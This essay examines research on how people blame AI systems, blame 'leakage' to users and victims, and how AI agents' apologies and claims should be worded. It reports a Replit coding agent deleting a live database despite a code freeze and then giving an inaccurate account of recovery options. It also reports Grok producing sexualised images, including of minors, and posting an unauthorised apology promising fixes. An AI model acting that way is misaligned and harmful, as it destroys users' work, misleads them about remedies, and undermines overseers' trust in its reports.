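By late 2026, evidence suggested that seeing AI as humanlike might have little to do with blaming it. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in stories about harm involving AI, then to rate how far the AI systems they used in everyday life could plan, control themselves, and feel pain and pleasure. People who gave higher ratings for planning and self-control blamed the AI in the stories only slightly more (a correlation of 0.12), and the correlation for pain and pleasure was similar (0.11). Neither was statistically significant, and the data rule out correlations above about 0.26.

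Joo changed how humanlike an AI seemed, whereas Nguyen and colleagues only measured what people already believed. These methods can give different results even when both are sound, because measuring beliefs can show their effect only if people differ in them. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, 66% of participants gave everyday AI a score of zero for both pain and pleasure, which limited the variation the study could use. An experimenter can create variation, as Joo did with Tony's guitar.

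However, this can't be the whole explanation. In another study, with no experimental manipulation, Joo asked 180 people about AI systems in stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share of responsibility, with correlations of 0.36 for planning and awareness and 0.39 for feelings and personality, but the AI's average share was still only 7.8%.

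Joo asked about the AI in the story, while Nguyen and colleagues told people to forget the stories and think about systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Someone can believe that ChatGPT has no self-control and also think that the AI in a story should have checked before it deleted anything. Joo's larger correlations might also arise because people who blamed the AI then rated its mind more highly to make sense of their answer. In the experiments, Joo avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to read about Tay or Tony.

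The participants also had different tasks. Nguyen and colleagues trained participants to look for a lack of reasonable care that caused a foreseeable harm, and an AI system could seem to meet that description without having any feelings. Joo asked about responsibility for a moral violation, and people may more naturally consider what the AI is like when answering that question.

Joo's experiments can't show which humanlike feature mattered. Tony's description gave him both hobbies and the ability to make intentional decisions, and it made people see more capacity for feeling and planning in him. An experimenter would have to vary cues of sentience and autonomy separately to distinguish their effects, for example by comparing an agent that sounds upset but only follows orders with one that speaks flatly but chooses its own methods.

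Until someone does this, the evidence is stronger for autonomy. Autonomy raised the AI's blame by 26 points out of 100 in the hacking stories, while Tay's biography raised it by 0.67 on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 11% of the scale. This comparison is rough, because letting an AI choose whether to commit a crime is a much bigger change than giving it personal details such as a dog. *Who is responsible?* also cites an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed a robot described as non-autonomous about as much as the surroundings, but blamed one described as autonomous almost as much as a human.

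In an experiment described by Kawai and colleagues, Kim and Hinds found that people gave an autonomous robot more blame and credit even when its autonomous behaviour had not directly contributed to the task. So appearing to make decisions can affect how much blame a robot gets, separately from what those decisions cause.

For the coding agent, this means leaving out a friendly face or a trembling voice might not help much. The agent has neither, and people could still blame it for choosing to delete the table. The software company also shouldn't simply hide that choice, because users need to know that the agent makes its own decisions so that they can limit its access. A sign of autonomy can therefore be accurate and still attract more blame than the agent's actual agency warrants.

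### Ruling out the AI as someone to blame

If the bookseller or a court accepts that the agent can't be at fault, the blame she placed on it could disappear, move to the deployer, or fall partly on her. Nguyen and colleagues call the last possibility *blame leakage*, meaning that blame first placed on an AI moves to its user or victim instead of its deployer.

In one study, 199 mock jurors each judged two of four stories. The stories were about a fan whose fake recordings of an influencer help a scammer stage a kidnapping, a man who follows a weight-loss plan that partly comes from an AI, an author whose manuscript leaks through an AI's training data, and an AI that deletes business records. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and divided all the fault again between the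 other three. The researchers reminded them of their earlier answers, so any change was unlikely to come from forgetting.

The story about business records resembles the bookseller's. Mr V runs an online electronics store and shares a server with his neighbour Mr U, who owns a restaurant. The server's provider has twice recommended its free backups to Mr V, but he hasn't set them up. When Mr U asks an AI to fix his slow website, it finds that the server is full, assumes that order data more than a week old no longer matters, and deletes it without asking. Most of the data belongs to Mr V, who loses $100,000.

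Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both stories they read, 69 (about 36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. The AI received some fault in 37% of judgements about the deleted records and 40% of those about the manuscript, but in 16% of those about the kidnapping and under 10% of those about the weight-loss plan. The researchers had written the stories so that the deployer contributed to the harm in the records and manuscript cases but not in the other two.

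Some jurors treated the AI as almost independent of the company. One gave it 65% of the fault because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and put no separate blame on the deployer. Another gave it 35% but pointed out that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. These jurors would presumably disagree about who should take over the AI's share.

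### Two ways to measure the leak

To decide whether blame has leaked, you need a view of where it should have gone. Nguyen and colleagues use two.

The *absolute* measure assumes that the deployer should take over all of the AI's fault, much as an employer can be liable for an employee's mistakes. They don't commit themselves to this view, but use it as a point of comparison. Let $a$ be the percentage that a juror first gave the AI, and let $\Delta_V$, $\Delta_U$ and $\Delta_D$ be the changes in the victim's, user's and deployer's percentages after the AI is ruled out. Then:

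$$L_{\text{abs}} = \Delta_V + \Delta_U = a - \Delta_D$$

Absolute leakage is the combined increase in blame on the victim and the user. It equals the part of the AI's share of blame that the deployer did not take over.

Suppose a juror first assigns 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the deployer takes over the AI's 15%, the deployer's share rises to 55%, and the victim's and user's shares stay the same.

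The *proportional* measure allows for a juror who simply crosses out the AI and keeps everyone else in the same proportions. The three remaining parties had 85% between them, so each share has to grow by a factor of 100/85. If $s$ is a party's first percentage, its expected new one is:

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{100\,s}{100 - a}$$

This gives expected shares of 11.8% for the victim, 47.1% for the deployer and 41.2% for the user. Proportional leakage, $L_{\text{prop}}$, is the total amount by which the victim's and user's new shares exceed their expected shares.

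Three participants really did begin with this division in the story about the manuscript, and they went on to do quite different things.

| What the juror did | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the deployer | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| Kept everyone in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0.1 |
| Moved blame away from the deployer | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

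The juror who kept everyone in proportion gave the victim 2 more points and the user 6 more, so absolute leakage was 8. Proportional leakage was close to zero because the new percentages were the expected ones rounded to whole numbers.

The most striking case is the juror who moved blame away from the deployer when the AI was ruled out as a target of blame. The deployer's share fell from 40% to 30%, while the victim's rose by 15 points and the user's by 10. Absolute leakage was therefore 25 points, of which 15 came from the AI and 10 from the deployer. Compared with the expected shares, the victim had 13.2 points too many and the user 3.8, a total of 17.1 when summed before rounding.

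Across the study, Nguyen and colleagues found absolute leakage in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, or 73%. In those 71, blame went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgements, or 27%. This measure leaves out the two judgements that had given the AI 100% of the blame, because they had no other shares to scale up. The researchers ignored changes of up to one percentage point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger.

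Both percentages are useful, but neither should be quoted alone. The 73% includes everyone who kept the remaining parties' shares of blame in proportion, and those jurors can't fairly be said to have turned against the victim. The 27% is better evidence that people shift blame towards users and victims, but it covers only judgements that blamed the AI in the first place, and those 26 cases are about 7% of all the judgements that passed the attention check.

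A victim who wants compensation has less reason to care whether a juror meant to shift blame or was only doing arithmetic. If a court reduces payment by the victim's share of the fault, each extra percentage point assigned to the victim on a $100,000 loss costs $1,000 either way. The bookseller could do especially badly, because she is both the user and the victim. If a juror divided fault in her case the way the juror who moved blame away from the deployer did, her combined share would rise from 45% to 70%.

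Seeing these costs might not change many jurors' minds. In the final part of the study, participants saw how their percentages would turn into payments. Some also learned of a legal rule that would sharply change what the victim could recover if a percentage crossed a certain threshold. They moved their percentage across it in only 10 of 258 judgements, and none of those who explained the change mentioned the money.

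### What leakage has to do with design

In the leakage study, Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the AI's wording or appearance. It had the same plain name in every story, had no face or voice, and never apologised. More than a third of participants still blamed it. The study doesn't show whether an apologetic or humanlike agent would attract more blame, or whether more of that blame would then leak.

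Everyone in the study also learned that the AI couldn't be at fault, so no comparison group divided the blame twice with the AI still available to blame. Some of the shift in blame may therefore come from people changing their minds on a second reading. The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and worked alone, whereas real jurors discuss a case together. The stories also gave most victims an obvious mistake, such as ignoring advice to make backups, which gave participants a reason to blame them. Less blame might shift to a victim who had done nothing careless.

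Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence that would worry a designer, in which a humanlike feature leads people to blame the AI and that blame then moves to the victim. Joo's experiments address the first step, and those of Nguyen and colleagues address the second. The size of the effect can be estimated very roughly from the 4.4 points that Tony's description added to the AI's share. If a court ruled out the AI and all of those points moved to the victim, the victim would recover $4,400 less on a $100,000 loss. That would matter to a small business, but Mr V, the victim in the deleted-records story, lost much more for other reasons, since jurors gave him an average of 41% of the fault once the AI was ruled out.

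Leakage is related to an older idea, the "moral crumple zone", which Madeleine Clare Elish described in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb blame, protecting the system and the organisation behind it. A safety driver in a mostly self-driving car might take the blame for a crash they had little chance of preventing.

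Unlike Elish's idea, blame leakage can reach a victim who never operated anything, but it applies only when someone has already blamed an AI. The hacking experiments suggest a limit to Elish's idea. Brown was the human nearest to the AI, but participants blamed him less when hacking was the AI's idea, and less still when they knew about a negligent developer. Perhaps the nearest human is most at risk of blame when people can't blame the machine and don't know what the company did.

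### Credit and gratitude

There are few experiments on credit for AI systems, and there seem to be even fewer on gratitude. Kim and Hinds found that autonomy increased credit as well as blame. Joo also describes a study by Dong and Bocian of decisions that a person and an AI make together. People tended to take responsibility for good outcomes and to assign responsibility for bad ones to the AI.

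This suggests that people may not give an AI system much credit when it succeeds. If the coding agent had tidied up the database perfectly, the bookseller might have credited her own instructions. But this tendency may depend on culture. Kawai and colleagues point out that people in Japan often blame themselves for failures, and their participants did hold themselves more responsible than the robot, with average ratings of 4.33 for themselves and 3.02 for the robot.

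According to *Who is responsible?*, people also tend to hold more people responsible for good events than for bad ones, perhaps because wrongly praising someone does less harm than wrongly accusing them. If they treat machines the same way, they could credit an AI system without giving less credit to the people who built it. The volunteer whose documentation led to the agent's clever solution would then miss out on credit mainly because nobody knew about them, not because the agent received it.

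None of these studies measured gratitude itself. You can credit a calculator with getting a sum right without feeling that it did you a favour. To find out whether a phrase like "I worked hard on this for you" draws gratitude, researchers would have to ask people whether they felt the system had meant well and whether they felt indebted to it.

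## Choosing the wording of apologies, promises and claims of credit

It is much easier to remove a phrase such as "I worked hard on this for you" than to make an agent less autonomous, so most designers will start with wording. Language models generate their own sentences, so designers shape the wording through training, standing instructions and, for serious errors, fixed templates. Some unwanted phrases will still get through.

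### What each phrase implies

The table covers eight kinds of phrase that the bookseller's coding agent might produce. A more capable system could earn some of them.

| Phrase | What it implies | When it would be accurate | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I decided you didn't need this table" | It weighed the options and chose for a reason | When the log records such a choice | "The agent deleted the table without checking whether the shop was using it" |
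| "I apologise" | It can recognise a wrong and has the standing to acknowledge it | When it responds to moral reasons and the wrong was its own | "This should not have happened", with any apology coming from the company |
| "I take full responsibility" | Others can hold it to demands and sanctions | When it is accountable, which the coding agent is not | "The company that runs this agent is responsible for putting this right" |
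| "I feel terrible" | It has feelings, including this one | When there is good evidence of both | "You have lost two years of orders" |
| "I will never do this again" | It will remember, and it controls what it does later | When a correction lasts and covers everything promised | "I have added a rule to this project's notes. It does not apply to other projects" |
| "I panicked" | An emotion overwhelmed its judgement | When there is evidence of the emotion and of its effect | "The agent ran the delete command straight after a search found nothing" |
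| "I worked hard on this for you" | It made an effort out of goodwill | When the work cost it something and it acted for the user's sake | "This took eleven attempts" |
| "It was my pleasure" | It enjoyed helping | When it can enjoy things | "You're welcome. The data came from your hosting company's backup" |

Two of the replacements still use "I" or a polite formula, because neither seems to do much harm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which replacing "the system" with "I" did not make a system seem more human overall. The change slightly affected how accurate and how risky the system seemed, sometimes in opposite directions. The verb after "I" probably matters more, since "decided" and "refused" imply a choice, unlike "ran", but this is a guess until someone tests the verbs separately.

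Replacing "I deleted the table" with "the table was deleted" leaves out both the agent and the company. The same overview makes a similar point about technical writing, where changing "learned" to "was trained" can hide the developers as effectively as "learned" does.

"I panicked" makes the agent seem less guilty but more like something that can be held responsible. Like Strawson's "He was pushed", it excuses one act without exempting the agent from blame in general. Only something that normally exercises judgement can lose it in a panic, so a user who accepts the excuse has also accepted that the agent is open to blame.

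Reminding users that a chatbot is a machine may not offset its expressions of remorse. In a study the overview also describes, Park and colleagues found that language expressing shared feeling made a chatbot seem more human when it was openly identified as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. So a designer can't assume that the disclaimer in "As an AI, I don't have feelings, but I am so sorry" will stop the apology from making the chatbot seem more human.

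### What a full apology requires

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that a chatbot's apology is worth no more than the recorded message that apologises for keeping you on hold. In one of their examples, a user complained to Microsoft Copilot that a wrong answer a few days earlier had cost them $130. Copilot had no details of the earlier conversation, but replied that it was really sorry to hear that, understood how frustrating this could be, and wanted to help make things right.

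A stranger could say "sorry to hear that" out of sympathy too. But Copilot also offered to give correct information "this time", which was an admission that it had been wrong before.

Magnus and colleagues compare such replies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a *categorical apology*, the weightiest and most formal kind. Smith lists twelve typical features, which describe an ideal, so a real apology can lack several and still count. Magnus and colleagues ask only whether the chatbot has each feature, but the company behind the coding agent can supply some of what the agent lacks.

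| Who could meet it | Features of a categorical apology |
|---|---|
| The coding agent, given accurate records | Acknowledges the facts; names each harm without hiding a large one behind a small one; identifies the moral principle at stake; reaches the victim |
| The company that deploys it | Accepts responsibility; has the standing to accept it; shares the principle with the victim; recognises the victim as a moral agent; commits to reform and redress |
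| Neither | Unconditional regret; sincere intentions; sorrow, guilt and sympathy |

Some of these placements are debatable. Theorists who think corporations can have intentions would say that a company can be sincere. A company can also at least stop defending the decision that led to the harm, which is part of unconditional regret. Individuals at the company can have everything on the list. An engineer who phones the bookseller may feel awful about her orders, and one who approved the release without a test also has the standing to apologise for that.

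Under this division, the agent should report what happened and the resulting damage, and the company should accept responsibility and promise changes. Written messages from either should leave out feelings.

Magnus and colleagues think chatbots can't apologise at all, which is a stronger claim than that they fall short of an ideal. One of their arguments is that apologising means doing something with words, as an umpire does when calling a player out. A spectator who shouts "Out!" may be right about the play, but the shout doesn't put the player out. Similarly, a chatbot with accurate beliefs about its mistake might still lack the standing to apologise for it.

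Some argue that an apology requires beliefs about *oneself*. A chatbot writes "I" because people wrote "I" in its training text. Repeating their first-person sentences doesn't give it first-person beliefs, just as hearing someone say "I am angry" doesn't lead you to believe that you are angry.

Parts of the argument depend on facts that are disputed or could change. Magnus and colleagues hold that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, but acknowledge that other philosophers think language models probably have something like beliefs. They also note that many chatbots keep nothing once the user closes the window, which is less true of an agent with project notes.

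Magnus and colleagues also observe that chatbots apologise whenever a user complains, even when the complaint is unjustified. This is harder to answer. You would soon stop listening to a colleague who did the same. Magnus and colleagues call such apologies "bullshit", extending the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to whether they are true, because the chatbot apologises without regard to whether anyone did anything wrong. A company can check its own product for this by complaining about a hundred correct answers and counting the apologies.

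### Why make-believe helps with statements and not with apologies

The philosopher Fintan Mallory has proposed that people who treat a chatbot's output as a claim are engaging in a kind of make-believe. If users are only pretending, perhaps none of this matters. Magnus and colleagues accept Mallory's proposal for the sake of argument and ask whether a chatbot's apologies could work as make-believe too.

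Their answer relies on a distinction from Kendall Walton, a philosopher of fiction. When a child pretends that the couch is a fire engine, the child is interested in the imagined fire engine, and a bathtub would do as well. When a friend tells you to find Orion's belt and look up from there, you also go along with a fiction, since there is no hunter in the sky, but you use it to find real stars. Magnus and colleagues call this second kind of make-believe *world-oriented*.

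Treating a chatbot's statements as assertions works like Orion. Suppose the coding agent writes, "The shop was using this table." The bookseller can treat the sentence as if someone had told her so, then check her shop to see whether it is true, even though nobody was really telling her anything.

If the agent writes "I am deeply sorry," the user can pretend that this is an apology, and that the agent regrets what it did and means to change. But this pretence gives her nothing she can use outside the fiction. Magnus and colleagues imagine a computer game character who apologises to the player for forgetting the player's real birthday. The player could play along, but it is hard to see what they would gain.

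They allow an exception for a system that apologises more profusely for graver mistakes and refuses to apologise when it has made none. Its apologies would indicate how bad a mistake was, so playing along with them would have some practical use.

That would be an improvement, but it reports severity indirectly. The bookseller would learn more if the agent wrote, "This is serious. The shop can't process refunds until someone restores the table." Magnus and colleagues are less absolute about design than about philosophy. They accept that apologetic language may have advantages for users, and that the balance could favour elaborate apologies if technology improves and users become savvier.

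### What users like about apologies

The same three philosophers belonged to a larger team that tested which replies users prefer. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people short conversations between a woman called Alice and a chatbot. The chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking, cited an article that didn't exist, or suggested nursing and teaching after Alice had said she liked problem-solving and teamwork. Alice pointed out the problem, and participants chose between two replies.

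All the replies began with "I'm sorry" or "I'm so sorry" and ended with the same correction. *Rote* apologies had nothing in between. *Explanatory* ones gave a cause, such as "I didn't account for the time zone difference". *Empathic* ones described the effect on Alice, such as the confusion and inconvenience the mix-up might have caused.

Ashktorab and colleagues ranked the wordings with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score that predicts how often people will choose it over each of the others. Over all 1,326 choices, explanatory apologies ranked first, empathic ones second and rote ones last, with statistically significant differences between all three. The order was the same for the booking mistake, but for the biased career advice people preferred the empathic apology to both alternatives. For the invented article, no preference was statistically significant.

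This is evidence against stripping an error message down to a bare correction, but it is weaker evidence for expressing remorse. About 51% of those who chose an explanatory apology appreciated the explanation. Among those who chose an empathic apology, the most common reasons were that it acknowledged the effect of the error (26%) and that its style was warm and sincere (25%). A message can explain a cause and describe an effect without expressing any feeling, though it would lose some of that warmth and sincerity.

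An apology that explains the error can also seem to make excuses or shift the blame. About 12% of the people who rejected an explanatory apology made this complaint. In the career example, the chatbot attributed its assumption to stereotypes in its training data, and some participants thought it was justifying sexism. A company that attributes a deletion to the language model it rents may also be accused of shifting the blame.

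The experiment also can't show whether people want an apology at all, since every reply included the word "sorry". Ashktorab and colleagues recommend adding a condition without it. Alice was also satisfied whatever the participant chose, but a bookseller without her orders would not be.

Most participants did not seem to think that anybody was apologising. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated chatbots' control over and responsibility for what they do at an average of 2.5, and about 31% of their explanations pointed to the humans behind the system. Participants who saw less agency in chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology. This could be reassuring, because it suggests that people can enjoy a kind message without being fooled by it, but it also means that correcting people's beliefs about a machine may do little to make its apologies less appealing.

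Companies also have reason to keep apologies because they can restore trust. Ashktorab and colleagues review an earlier study by Correia and colleagues in which a robot that attributed an error to itself kept people's trust better than one that shifted the blame. The robot said, "There was a failure in my speech module". This statement admits a technical fault without expressing remorse, so the extended policy allows it.

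Restoring trust helps the user only if the system deserves it. If the coding agent apologises well but is still just as likely to delete a table, the bookseller would be better off not trusting it.

### The Replit agent's confession

The bookseller is invented, but something similar happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur who was trying out Replit's AI coding agent. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025).

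When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had destroyed months of work in seconds and that this was "a catastrophic failure on my part". According to Tom's Hardware, it also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and when asked to rate its behaviour, it gave itself 95 out of 100 on a data catastrophe scale.

The confession did not give Lemkin reliable guidance on what to do next. The agent told him that he could not restore the data by rolling back the database, but he then recovered it himself. After an agent admits to so much, a user may well assume that the rest of its account is true. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's account.

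Fortune's summary also says the agent admitted to panicking "in response to empty queries". An engineer could check the logs to see whether the agent's searches had returned nothing just before the deletion, and if they had, Replit could fix how the agent handles empty results. Probably nobody could check whether the agent panicked, and the word "panic" adds only an emotion and a plea for leniency.

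Readers of the headline, in which the tool wiped the database and then apologised, saw the machine take responsibility. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, also took responsibility. He wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and announced that Replit was separating customers' test databases from their live ones, improving its rollback system and building a mode in which the agent could only plan. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

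Masad supplied most of what a company can supply from Smith's list, including reform and redress. Lemkin's complaint had also been about the product. He wrote that he understood Replit was a tool, and asked how anyone could use it for real work if it ignored orders. So the agent's dramatic confession did not stop him from holding the company to account, though his large audience and the chief executive's reply within days may have helped.

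### Grok's apology and xAI's silence

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women, and some of children, so that they appeared in little clothing. Grok complied and posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before Musk posted about the feature.

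On 1 January, Grok's account posted a message addressed to the "community". It began "I deeply regret an incident on Dec 28, 2025" and described an image of two young girls that Grok had generated. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'*, the message also promised that xAI would review its processes. In another post, the account said "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them".

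News organisations reported these posts much as they would report a spokesperson's statements. Reuters, for example, ran the headline *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026). CBS News went further in *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors*, writing that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility". But Grok wrote the apology because a user had asked it to, as Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) points out.

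xAI's own reply to reporters was "Legacy Media Lies". The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* describes this as an automatic response and argues that it should have been the story. On this view, a headline like "Grok apologizes" suggests that somebody at xAI has found the problem and is dealing with it, when nobody there had said so.

The people in charge placed responsibility elsewhere. One X user wrote that accusing Grok was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad", since the person holding the pen decides what to write. Musk replied that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Soap Central's *We're not kidding*. On 14 January, Lawfare reports, he claimed he was unaware of any naked images of minors. xAI later sued a user over such material, according to The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk's xAI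 sues users for creating deepfake CSAM*.

The public therefore heard a chatbot accept responsibility while its owner assigned it to users. Users who requested these images did deserve blame. But X, unlike a pen maker, could decide which requests its product would fulfil. It showed this control when it limited image generation to paying users on 8 January and later said it would stop Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing.

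The Present Age's claim that the headlines let xAI's executives escape blame is harder to establish. Many X users responded to the apology by blaming the developers. French officials reported the images to prosecutors, and Lawfare describes fierce pushback from Indonesia, Malaysia and the United Kingdom. The chatbot's apology clearly didn't protect the company from everyone, though xAI might have come under more pressure if the headlines had led with its refusal to comment.

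Designers can learn a narrower lesson from Grok about the word "we". When an employee writes "we are urgently fixing this", someone has usually been told to fix it, but a language model can produce the sentence whether or not anyone is working on the problem. The system should therefore make a promise on the company's behalf only if the company has supplied it. If a user asks for an apology, the system can explain that it does not speak for the company and give the address of someone who does.

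### One error message in three versions

Suppose that the company behind the bookseller's coding agent is called Fernhill Software. A contrite message about the deletion might read:

> I am so sorry. I deleted your orders, and I know how much they mean to your business. This was entirely my fault. I should have been more careful, and I promise to do better.

This wording is more honest than the agent's original confession because it drops the claim that the agent saw the table was live and panicked. But it doesn't tell the bookseller whether she can get her orders back or whom to call. It raises the question of fault but gives an answer she can't use, and only the agent's notes back its promise.

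A plain message that names a responsible party might read:

> The coding agent deleted the "orders" table at 14:12 today. Your shop was using this table, which held two years of orders. The log has no record of a check before the deletion. You may be unable to fill recent orders or answer customers about them. Fernhill Software runs this agent and is responsible for putting this right. It asks that you not change the database until an engineer has looked for backups. Its recovery team has this report and will phone you by 16:00.

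The message explains the cause and describes the effect, both of which participants in the apology experiment liked. It also avoids the mistake Replit's agent made, which was guessing about backups. A fixed template filled in from the log would be safer than a message the language model composes. Fernhill can use the last two sentences only if they are true. If nobody works on Sundays, Sunday's message has to give a different time.

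The message also contains no apology from Fernhill. The company could add one, but an apology that software sends after every deletion is rote, even with the company's name on it. An apology from the engineer who phones would mean more.

A message in the style of "only a tool" might read:

> The task has ended and some data may have changed. This agent is only a tool and can make mistakes. Always check its output and keep your own backups.

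This is a bad message, even though nothing in it is false and, as the extended policy recommends, it makes the agent seem less responsible than the contrite version does. It hides the loss, and its advice to check the output comes too late for someone whose data is gone. Like the comparison with a pen, it draws attention only to the user. Mentioning backups could be particularly harmful, since the mock jurors in the study of blame leakage put much of the fault on a shopkeeper who had neglected his backups.

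A message can describe the machine accurately and still lead users to blame the wrong person. A designer who removes the agent's apology so that users don't blame the agent needs to name the company in its place. The plain version does this, but it is longer and colder, and Fernhill would have to test it with users to learn whether they understand it as intended.

### Two reasons to make a system seem less responsible

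Fernhill might still want to make its agent sound less responsible than the evidence suggests. Schwitzgebel and Sebo call the equivalent choice for moral status "rounding down" and distinguish two reasons for it.

Users tend to err in a known direction. Schwitzgebel and Sebo compare a designer who corrects for this to a sniper who aims to one side of the target to allow for the wind. Suppose Fernhill finds that when it tells users the agent "chose" to delete a table, they imagine that the agent defied them. The agent did select the command, so "chose" is defensible, but "deleted without checking" would give users a more accurate idea of what happened.

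The other reason is that one kind of error does more damage than the other. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a chatbot that could persuade users to harm themselves or others if they saw it as human-like. Its designers might play down its human-like features even if those features accurately signaled some moral status. Fernhill might similarly reason that blaming an agent too much could leave a victim without compensation, while blaming it too little would hurt hardly anyone. It might then call every agent "only a tool", whatever the agent can do.

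A designer who chooses wording only to avoid the worse harm risks deceiving people, because the designer then wants them to react in a way that doesn't fit the AI's actual agency. Schwitzgebel and Sebo think this approach is easier to defend if you judge actions by their consequences.

One way to tell which reason a company is acting on is to ask whether it could explain the wording to its users. Fernhill could publish a note saying that it avoids "chose" because people read defiance into it. It would be much more awkward to admit that the agent may be able to answer for some of its actions, but that Fernhill would rather users didn't think so.

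For the present coding agent, the two reasons lead to nearly the same message because there is so little responsibility to hide. They would lead to different messages for a later agent that responded to moral reasons and kept what it learned from criticism. Calling that agent "only a tool" would discourage users from making complaints that it could understand and act on.

Designers also need evidence that a bias exists before they correct for it. Studies differ on how much human-like features increase blame, and people who blame a machine less than a human for the same act may be responding appropriately. If a company assumes that users blame its agent too much and tones down the agent's messages without checking, users could end up blaming the agent too little.

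## Changing the system, and showing which people answer for it

Fernhill can fix its coding agent's messages by rewriting them. But "I will never do this again" is misleading only because the agent can't keep the promise, so Fernhill could either cut the sentence or build an agent that can keep the promise.

### Removing the cue or adding the capacity

Schwitzgebel and Sebo discuss the same choice for moral status, using two imaginary video games from 2050. In *Grand Theft Auto 8*, players punch, stab and shoot thousands of characters who seem to suffer but feel nothing. The developers could remove the mismatch by making the characters sentient, but then every installed copy of the game would contain thousands of suffering beings. In *Animal Crossing 8*, the characters are sentient and happy, but they behave so unrealistically that players think they feel nothing. Removing their sentience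 would also fix the mismatch, but it would wipe out a happy population. Schwitzgebel and Sebo think both changes would be perverse.

In a third case, the characters in *Grand Theft Auto* suffer, but players don't realise it. The developers could tell players the truth and redesign the game to reduce the suffering, or they could make the characters non-sentient. Though tempting, the second option may conflict with the principle that people who are causing a vulnerable population to suffer should ordinarily end the suffering without eliminating the population. Schwitzgebel and Sebo aren't sure whether an update that removes sentience would destroy existing beings or only prevent future ones from existing.

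This warning applies only partly to responsibility. The repair in the first game is bad because suffering harms whoever suffers, but being able to answer for your conduct doesn't harm you in that way. If Fernhill's agent could remember criticism and act on it, the next customer would probably benefit and nobody would be worse off.

The warning applies in full if, as Madva thinks, a responsible agent must be able to feel hurt by blame. Fernhill could then make its agent deserve anger only by making it able to be hurt by anger, which would mean creating a being that suffers just so that an apology is justified. Fernhill can avoid this by adding abilities that have no obvious connection to pain, such as keeping accurate records, and by never letting the agent say "I feel terrible".

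The repair in the second game also has a counterpart. Suppose a later version of the agent stops when it learns that real customers would lose their orders, but its interface is so bland that users treat the agent as a tool. Fernhill could remove the mismatch by making the agent insensitive to such reasons. This would be a bad idea even if the agent had no welfare, because the agent would start deleting orders again. Fernhill should change the interface instead.

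A designer should usually remove the misleading phrase first, because that is quick and creates nothing that could suffer. New capacities are worth adding when they would help users anyway, but each one justifies only the phrases that depend on it. A lasting memory, for example, could justify "I will remember this" but not "I take full responsibility".

### Four capacities a designer could add

Some additions would make the coding agent itself more answerable. Others would only help Fernhill keep its own promises.

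Records mostly help Fernhill. With a complete log, it can tell the bookseller what happened, but a list of commands doesn't include the agent's reasons. Fernhill could also make the agent write down its reason before each deletion, such as "the shop has not read this table for a year". A separate program would check the claim and block the deletion if it was false. The stated reason would then affect what the agent could do, unlike an excuse written afterwards. This would make the agent slightly more answerable, although it could still give a reason that passed the check but had little to do with why it chose the table.

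A correction can persist in two ways. Fernhill could block every copy of the agent from deleting a table without a customer's approval. "This will not happen again" would then be nearly true, but the agent would deserve no credit for it, just as a shop assistant deserves none for leaving the money in a locked till. Alternatively, the agent could learn from the complaint. If losing the orders table taught it to be careful with customers' addresses and unpaid invoices as well, it would have learned something like the reason behind the complaint. That would be evidence of answerability, and McGeer thinks blame produces this kind of change in people. Fernhill should install the block in either case, because nobody can be sure what the agent has learned until it is next in a position to delete a table.

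Giving the agent the power to undo damage would help the bookseller most. Fernhill could keep every deleted table for 30 days and let the agent restore it on request. It could also let the agent issue small refunds and pass larger claims to a person. These powers would add almost nothing to the agent's own responsibility, because the money and the storage are Fernhill's. A cashier who refunds a customer from the till is also using the employer's money, but a cashier can feel sorry as well.

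A stable identity is harder to provide. Fernhill can number each incident and record which version of the agent was running, with which permissions. It can also give later sessions access to this record, so that the bookseller doesn't have to explain the incident again. These steps make the agent's history traceable, but they don't make its copies one agent. The copies would probably count as one agent only if criticism of one changed the others and a new model took on its predecessor's commitments. Schwitzgebel and Sebo point out that AI systems might divide into copies, merge, or share mental states, so our ideas about who did what may not suit them.

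Fernhill could easily fake this capacity. If it called the agent "Fern" and kept the name and personality when it replaced the language model, users would think they were dealing with the same individual, and might forgive or distrust the new model for what the old one did. The name would be a new accountability cue for a capacity the agent lacks.

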